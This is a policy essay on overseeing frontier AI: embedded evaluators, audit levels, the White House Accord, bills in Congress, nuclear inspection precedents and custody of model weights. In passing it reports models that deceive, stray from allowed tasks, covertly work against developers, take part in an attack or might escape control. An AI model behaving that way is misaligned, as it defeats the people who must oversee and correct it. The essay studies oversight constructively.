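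Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because they make the later agreements verifiable. A company that promises to slow down has to be able to prove it to competitors who suspect it of cheating.

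Amodei wanted the evaluators to have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and he asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. In November he included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with required risk assessments, testing and auditing, a general slowing of the frontier, and speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.

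The evaluators' job description does not include stopping a model. According to The Decoder, Amodei instead wants a government agency that can block or withdraw models whose risks are unacceptable. He sees inspection as one part of a larger system, but companies that adopt only inspection keep every decision for themselves.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was pushing companies towards danger, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Embedded evaluators answer part of this objection because they can tell outsiders whether a company keeps its promises. But the company writes those promises, and under a voluntary scheme it also picks the evaluators.

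### The evaluators' conditions

Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon joined Amodei and Altman in supporting embedded evaluators. The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September was a response to all five. It set out what the signatories would need before they considered the results credible:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
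2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The company keeps non-disclosure agreements narrow, allows unfiltered contact with its board, and limits redactions to a short process with specified grounds.
4. The company does not retaliate. Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
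5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The protection from retaliation addresses the problem David Nutt faced, since an inspector who expects to lose her position for an unwelcome finding is in practice an adviser. There is a separate question of who should fund that protection. The requirement for several organizations also seems wise given METR's experience at Anthropic, because a second team might have interpreted the same ambiguous evidence differently.

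The grounds for redaction are loose. They cover personal privacy, security, public safety, customers' information and intellectual property, and almost anything that reveals how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property. Anthropic could probably have defended its redactions under the letter's terms.

The letter also leaves out a duty to respond, which would require the company to accept each recommendation or explain why it rejected it. Without that duty, a company could meet all five conditions and never respond to a report. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap by recommending that each company make a senior employee formally accountable for dealing with the findings, and publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations it will adopt. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the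 board and, in particularly bad cases where everything else had failed, to the government.

Those proposals are still voluntary. The signatories wanted conditions like theirs to be standardized, codified and enforced. They pointed to AEF-1, the forum's standard for the terms on which evaluators work. Its early adopters included Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

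### What the companies agreed to

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their terms for outside assessors within about a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) included extracts from its contracts with assessors. The contracts required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms themselves as confidential.

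Anthropic still had a veto over one METR review published in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that METR had agreed to the work under older terms and that they had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

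METR's embedded team has a stronger position. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company can still demand the removal of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI divided its work among four organizations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire, as well as further terms for Apollo.

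The table compares these arrangements, with dashes marking gaps in the comparison. SecureBio also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, but it is not included because detailed terms are lacking.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Scope | Publication | Redaction | If the company won't confirm a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employee-like, for six people with company equipment and workspace | Ongoing | Risk assessments, including the speed-up of AI research | METR publishes, with no company veto | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it | — |
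| Anthropic and Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Both firms plan investment over five years | Testing of models, alignment and safeguards | No settled standard for reporting | — | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo must establish it independently or leave it out, but can report the refusal |
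| OpenAI and METR | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | — | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | — | — | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and records | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; a board committee gets the full text | Transluce can report refused requests for access and their effect |
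| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internals of models | — | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | — |

Apollo's work centers on four claims, and it will look for evidence against each. Two of them are that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers and that monitors would detect any reasoning behind such an attempt. This partly addresses Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to refute.

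Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend. Under the rule about confirming facts, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It needs OpenAI to formally attest that the statement is true, or evidence of its own, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would probably learn that something remained unconfirmed without learning what it was.

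There is a reasonable case for this rule, because engineers can be wrong and a company deserves the chance to correct a rumour. But it also gives the company some control over facts that no document records. Apollo's right to report a refusal keeps the rule from becoming a veto, because a company that refused repeatedly would appear to be hiding something.

Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but it may publish results only on released models. Transluce can therefore use its findings on the risks of internal use to press OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will get the complete report, but not to build pressure through customers, newspapers or legislators.

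OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported this as one of seven principles the company announced in September. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. The delay suits a flaw in a monitoring system better than a finding about the model's tendencies, which may take months to correct while the company keeps using the model.

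### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers told NPR in November that the actual terms were much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

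OpenAI also keeps a list of approved employees. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer with doubts about a safety test would therefore have to let OpenAI know that she wanted to talk. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Unplanned conversations are probably the most useful for this.

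OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

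Both sides can be right, because access to training checkpoints and raw reasoning is much more than most outsiders had a year earlier, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

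Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He thought the company might be retreating to the Accord, the weaker commitment. Because the pledge was voluntary, OpenAI could reinterpret it, and critics could do little except point this out.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei proposed, but it is new. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

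### Grading an audit

Without a standard, "audited" could mean two weeks of supervised testing or a permanent team with access to everything. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI founder Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence an outsider can have in their conclusions.

At the first level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. This roughly matches the best evaluations being done when the paper appeared. AAL-2 auditors take longer, see more non-public information and examine how the company as a whole manages risk. AAL-3 auditors work more continuously and rely less on trusting what the company tells them. AAL-4 auditors verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Governments might need this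 level before relying on each other's treaty promises. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Transluce's six-week pilot would probably count as AAL-1. METR's work at Anthropic has features of AAL-2, since it is open-ended and covers the company's research practices as well as its models. Neither comes near AAL-4, because a company that selects what evaluators can see could hide something from them.

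The scale measures confidence, and auditors at any level may have no power to stop a release. An AAL-4 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model is dangerous, and the company could still release it. But a board or a court would find that warning much harder to dismiss than one from an AAL-1 audit, so higher assurance increases the pressure that exposure puts on the company.

### The White House Accord and Illinois law

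The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic described one of them as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines under the Accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due, and some contracts may need revision almost immediately.

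Illinois went further by requiring an audit by law. According to Charnock and colleagues, the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to independently audit its compliance with these requirements.

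A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework required, which is narrower than the investigations METR and Apollo want to conduct. A company with an unambitious framework could presumably pass while running a serious risk, and an evaluator looking for unknown dangers would have to go beyond those requirements. But a company cannot quietly abandon a legal duty as it can a chief executive's pledge.

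Neither the commitments reported under the Accord nor the audit duty in SB 315 gives the auditor power to stop a model. The Accord's auditors work under contracts with the companies, and an Illinois auditor who finds a violation must rely on someone else to act on it. Bills that would let the federal government block a model were before Congress in December, but none had become law.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

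American nuclear power plants have given inspectors employee-like access for decades. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power among the fields where outsiders routinely work on site, and cite the American regulation that governs this access. It requires plants to give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once the inspectors have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. The plant must also provide them with a rent-free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

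The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The inspectors work at the plant full time, visiting the control room, reading the operators' logs and watching maintenance and safety tests. The NRC publishes their reports and has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one site, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

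The AI evaluators asked for much of this in September. The resident inspector also shows that a complex operation can keep running with a permanent outsider present, which companies might otherwise doubt.

The comparison fails because a resident inspector works for a regulator with power over the plant. The plant cannot choose her, decline to renew her contract or decide which employees she may meet. Her findings go to an agency that can increase its oversight and, if necessary, order the reactor to shut down, though she does not usually close a plant herself. The NRC ordered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down on 31 March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Managers who talk to a resident inspector know that the agency has this power, even if she never mentions it. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cited as a precedent also work for authorities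 with power over the banks they supervise.

Both precedents show that deep access is practical and that outsiders can use it without taking over the business. But they provide little evidence about inspection without a veto, because neither shows that a company would change course for an inspector who could only publish.

The inspectors also have an easier scientific task than AI evaluators. A resident inspector can compare the plant with its licence and detailed technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working before the reactor may run. An AI evaluator has no such document. She has to investigate how the system behaves and argue about what would count as safe, often at the same time.

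Resident inspectors can miss a serious fault even when they have a licence to check against and a regulator to back them. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, boric acid corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel over years, until less than a centimetre of stainless-steel lining held back the pressure at one spot. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that its owner could check for cracks in the lid's nozzles. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February, so workers didn't find the cavity until March.

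## The case for power to block

At Davis-Besse, the regulator had the power to shut down the reactor and chose to wait. An outside scientist at an AI company has no such power and must rely on someone else to act on her findings. Supporters of a binding power to block think this reliance will fail in the cases that matter most, when the company has strong reasons to go ahead and there is little time to change its mind.

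### Why a warning may fail

Competition is part of the problem. Suppose two rival companies each have a model with a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and each would bear a tenth of the harm from its own model. As before, the harm is 99 times as bad as C, the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the model then has an expected cost to each company of about 0.5C. A company that holds back alone loses customers to its rival, which raises the cost of a needless delay to 2C. The delay has a 95% chance of being needless, so the expected cost of holding back is 1.9C. Since that is more than 0.5C, the company will release its model.

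Now suppose somebody stops both companies at once. Neither loses customers to the other, and most of their sales come later. If the delay costs each company 0.4C, both are better off than if both had released, but neither could have reached this result by heeding a warning on its own.

Anthropic's recent behaviour fits this argument fairly well. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. At the end of November, his company promised that when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research for the first 14 days after training. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the announcement, that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. Anthropic has therefore committed to a much shorter wait on its own than it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

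But companies can show restraint despite competition. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. However, a company can end its own restraint whenever it likes. Anthropic described these steps as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

Irreversible harm is another reason for a veto. A company can release a delayed model later, but nobody can recover stolen weights or undo an epidemic. When more testing is likely to narrow the estimate of p, waiting has some value even for people whose threshold is a little above the current estimate. This argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it within hours. It is strongest for weights that anyone can download, agents that might escape, and harm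 that happens before anyone notices.

Warnings can also come too late, sometimes even when they come before release. According to Fortune (2026), the attack on Hugging Face involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model. A scientist with a veto only over releases could not have prevented that model's part in the attack.

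OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training afterwards, while the company improved its isolation and monitoring. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August the company's tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and that it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. So a company can halt training at short notice. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, even though it had just lost control of its agents.

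Many advocates of regulation object to this. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, and argued that transparency would keep falling short without them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff made a similar case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he wrote that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves, and that this had failed.

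None of these arguments settles who should hold the power. Outside scientists could hold it as members of a company committee. A regulator could hold it and employ scientists to do the testing. The law could also require a private auditor's certificate before a release, which the auditor could block by refusing to sign.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already has a committee that can delay launches over safety concerns. Peters reported in September 2024 that the company was turning its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board with this authority. Its chair and only academic scientist was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole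 Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

The committee still had four members when Kolter spoke to the Associated Press in late 2025. According to the interview, the committee can halt the release of any model it considers unsafe. Kolter said its concerns went well beyond existential threats and included the effects of chatbots on mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

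Kolter has some independence from the business. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, he sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the for-profit company's board, whose meetings he may observe. He is not an employee, so he counts as an external scientist, though a director is much closer to a company than a visiting evaluator is.

A veto is of little use to his committee if it hears only the case for release, and its information comes largely from the people it is supposed to check. Peters reported that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The embedded evaluators could improve this, since Transluce's full report will go to the committee.

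The best recent test of the committee would be GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

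This explains why OpenAI held the model back, but not who made the decision or what role Kolter's committee played. If the committee overruled executives who wanted to release the model in October, the case is the best evidence so far that a scientist's veto can work inside an AI company. If the staff stopped the model themselves, it is evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own tests. The staff may also have given up on the model because they expected the committee to refuse it. A veto can be effective in this way without being used, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a veto that nobody takes seriously.

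OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing when the committee considered a model, what it decided and whether it asked for changes. The details of the tests could stay secret. The public now has to trust the committee much as it would otherwise have to trust the company.

### Amodei's changing proposals

A regulator would hold its power under a law that no chief executive can rewrite. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is the most prominent call for such a regulator from inside the industry. He had previously favoured transparency rules. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own safety policy, where minor requirements could take up nearly all the effort.

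He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now wanted to treat frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test each one for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model, or reverse its release, if the risks were unacceptable.

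Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying framework, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The government would have power to "block or deter" deployment, wording that also allows a weaker version in which a company pays a fine and releases the model anyway.

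In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

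A court might well decide that a 5% chance of disaster at some unknown date is not an "imminent" risk. The draft would then have allowed the model to proceed, however large the potential disaster.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the company's draft bill could make it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson had defended the draft as the June framework in legal form, but the company promised to revise it after the protests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

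Amodei's five legislative principles of November go much further than the draft. According to Parekh, they would have companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed third parties would examine the models, and the principles would create a power to block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a more powerful model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

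The extension to training matters most because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. It also makes the regulator's work much harder, because a training run, unlike a release, lasts for months and produces many checkpoints, any of which may need a decision. Amodei called the November text an early outline, and that outline will need a rule for when a model has changed enough to require a new test.

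### Private verifiers

A regulator does not have to do the testing itself. In June, Amodei was open to testing by either a government agency or private organizations that the government would authorize and inspect. Supporters of private testing call these independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

The argument for IVOs is that government cannot keep up with AI. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, said that AI moves faster than any law and that a competitive market of verifiers would do better than fixed rules. The government would state what result it wanted, and verifiers would compete to find good ways of measuring it, which suits a science whose methods are not yet settled.

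Companies might choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Anthropic's June framework tried to prevent this by rating evaluators and having a system assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework also barred financial ties between evaluators and companies. The looser October draft let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

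The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was built around IVOs. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would license and oversee them and would have 180 days to write the rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, adds that Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies.

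A verifier under that bill could not stop a model herself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill, explains that if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. The verifier would judge the science, the attorney general would decide whether to bring the case, and a judge would make the order. Each could correct the others' mistakes, but a dangerous model might stay in use while they did so.

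### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's name on the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

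| Proposal | Who judges the science | Who can block | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use and before release |

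In all of these bills, scientists do the testing and a government official makes the decision. The bills would give the state a veto and give outside scientists a protected way to reach the official who holds it. Most defenders of the advisory role could accept that, because an accountable official still decides. The dispute in American politics is mainly over whether the company or the government should decide, and hardly anyone proposes that scientists decide alone.

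MONITOR and FRONTIER put the burden of proof on different sides. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until someone approves it, so a company that can't show its model is safe has to wait. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a model went ahead unless a verifier found it too dangerous and an attorney general persuaded a court. If Weinberg was right that science cannot settle the chance of a very rare disaster, each side will rarely be able to prove its case, so the outcome will depend largely on which side has to. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, seems to favour putting the burden on the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Maloy as saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

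The SAFE AI draft reaches furthest into development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research.

Other proposals would put different officials in charge. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington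 block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The government was already blocking AI models while Congress was still discussing whether to create a power to do so. On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing. Two days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which exist to stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign countries. Anthropic returned the models to the market on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

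In October the legal publication Lawfare described a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, even though the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion and called the federal framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration had reportedly finished that unpublished framework by early August.

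Government testers may well have advised on the order, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued it. But the public does not know which tests, if any, led officials to act, or what evidence persuaded them to let the models return 19 days later. Outside scientists had no legal power over either decision. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the result as ad hoc governance, in which the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export-control directives.

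The episode shows that a power to block can be enforced quickly, since officials stopped two leading models within days and the companies complied. It gives little support to the claim that such a power makes decisions more scientific, because without published findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the government prevented a disaster or kept two useful models off the market for nearly three weeks for no good reason. MONITOR would give approval a proper legal basis, and Hashim and colleagues see it as formalizing what the administration already does.

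### Politics and incumbents

The events of June are also the best argument critics of a veto have. A government that can block a model can punish a company it dislikes and favour one whose owner supports the president. It could also threaten to block a model to get something else it wants, and a company whose income depends on the next release would find it hard to refuse.

Amodei's answer was to limit the power to four named risks, base it on a third party's assessment, and protect it against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Courts can also help, and Jacobs' office promised "due process" alongside strong oversight. If the law required officials to publish the scientists' assessment and explain any departure from it, a block for political reasons would at least be easier to recognize.

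These protections can have a serious drawback, as the October draft shows. A strict definition of the risk makes it harder to block a model for bad reasons, but also harder to block one for good reasons when the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic had lost two models to a government order four months before the draft leaked, so it had an understandable interest in a narrow definition. That interest does not make the definition wrong, but it is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write it.

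One compromise is to require less evidence for short orders than for long ones. An official could stop a model for perhaps two weeks on a scientist's reasonable suspicion, but would need stronger evidence and a court's approval to extend the order. A mistaken order would then do little harm, and the government could not keep a model off the market indefinitely on suspicion alone. The SAFE AI outline includes something like the short order, a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

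Regulation could also protect the companies already ahead. Karpf distrusted Amodei's plan partly because Anthropic was in the lead. Testing and legal work cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they take up more of a small company's budget. An incumbent could also keep selling an approved model while a challenger waited for permission.

Size thresholds prevent most of the harm to competition. Anthropic's framework would exempt companies below its limits, and the July version of FRONTIER varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company may still build something dangerous, especially if it can copy what a larger one has learned, so the thresholds give up some safety to protect competition. The advantage to a company with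 an approved model is harder to remove. A regulator would have to hold old models to the same standard as a newcomer's and be willing to withdraw them when new evidence appeared.

### Delay and the shortage of experts

AI companies release models quickly. OpenAI has recently released a new version roughly every eight weeks, so a 30-day review that began only when a model was finished would take up more than half of that interval. Some delays would also make people less safe. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps defenders fix them, and blocking its release would keep it from defenders as well as attackers.

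Reviewers can avoid much of this delay. If they start during training, as the embedded evaluators do, they will know a good deal about a model by the time the company wants to release it. A regulator could also let vetted defenders use a model while keeping it closed to everyone else. Sometimes, though, the rule is meant to impose a wait. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, which would be pointless if they could shorten the wait by finishing their paperwork early.

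The shortage of people who can do the reviews is a more serious difficulty. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too little to assess models systematically. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would have made CAISI's evaluation compulsory but allowed companies to release a model if the agency missed its deadline. It concluded that this requirement would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to do the evaluations. If the agency were overworked, companies could release models before it had finished evaluating them, and a company could make this more likely by submitting a model when the evaluators were busy.

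If the default were reversed, so that an unfinished review kept the model off the market, the companies would bear the effects of the shortage and would press the agency to finish quickly. A rushed approval may be worse than no approval because customers will rely on it.

Private verifiers would bring in more people, but they would recruit from the same small group of researchers as the government and the AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would increase demand for these researchers by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Putting the burden of proof on companies helps somewhat, because the agency then has to check a safety case rather than build one, but it still needs people who can recognize a bad one. Congress could pay for them with a levy on the companies, though training them would take longer than passing the bill.

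The bills also have a timing problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for OpenAI to release nine or ten new versions at its recent pace. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the emergency power to halt a model, more than a year before most of the testing system existed to advise on using that power.

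## The case for scientific custody

A Commerce Secretary who orders a company to halt a model needs the company to obey, because the model stays on the company's servers and the company's engineers have to switch it off. A custodian who holds the weights, or a key that decrypts them, does not need the company to obey.

The difference between a veto and custody matters most if the company wants to cheat. It can defy a veto by continuing in secret, and if it uses the model only in-house, outsiders may never find out. It would need a hidden copy of the weights or a stolen key to get around a custodian. Custody might also restrain an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, because encrypted weights would make it harder for the agent to start copies of itself elsewhere.

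No frontier AI company has given outside scientists custody of a model, so the evidence has to come from custody of other dangerous things, mainly nuclear weapons and smallpox.

### An international owner for the atom

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his undersecretary, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electric utility, led the board of consultants that did the technical work. Its members included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The State Department published their proposals in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), now better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

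The consultants concluded that inspection alone could not work, because the same reactor could make plutonium for peaceful power or for a bomb. An inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions, which rival nations would have good reason to hide. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, so the mine itself would be a "red light", whatever they meant to do with the ore. Applied to AI, this would replace the hard question of whether a training run is safe with the easier one of whether anyone outside the authorized laboratory is training a large model.

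Because atomic technology was changing quickly, they also expected an agency that only policed it to fall behind and miss new dangers. The Authority would therefore design reactors, search for ores and study atomic explosives itself. They doubted that good scientists would join or stay in an organization that only inspected and forbade.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leaving the safer work to nations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which could not readily be made into a bomb, for research reactors and eventually for power stations.

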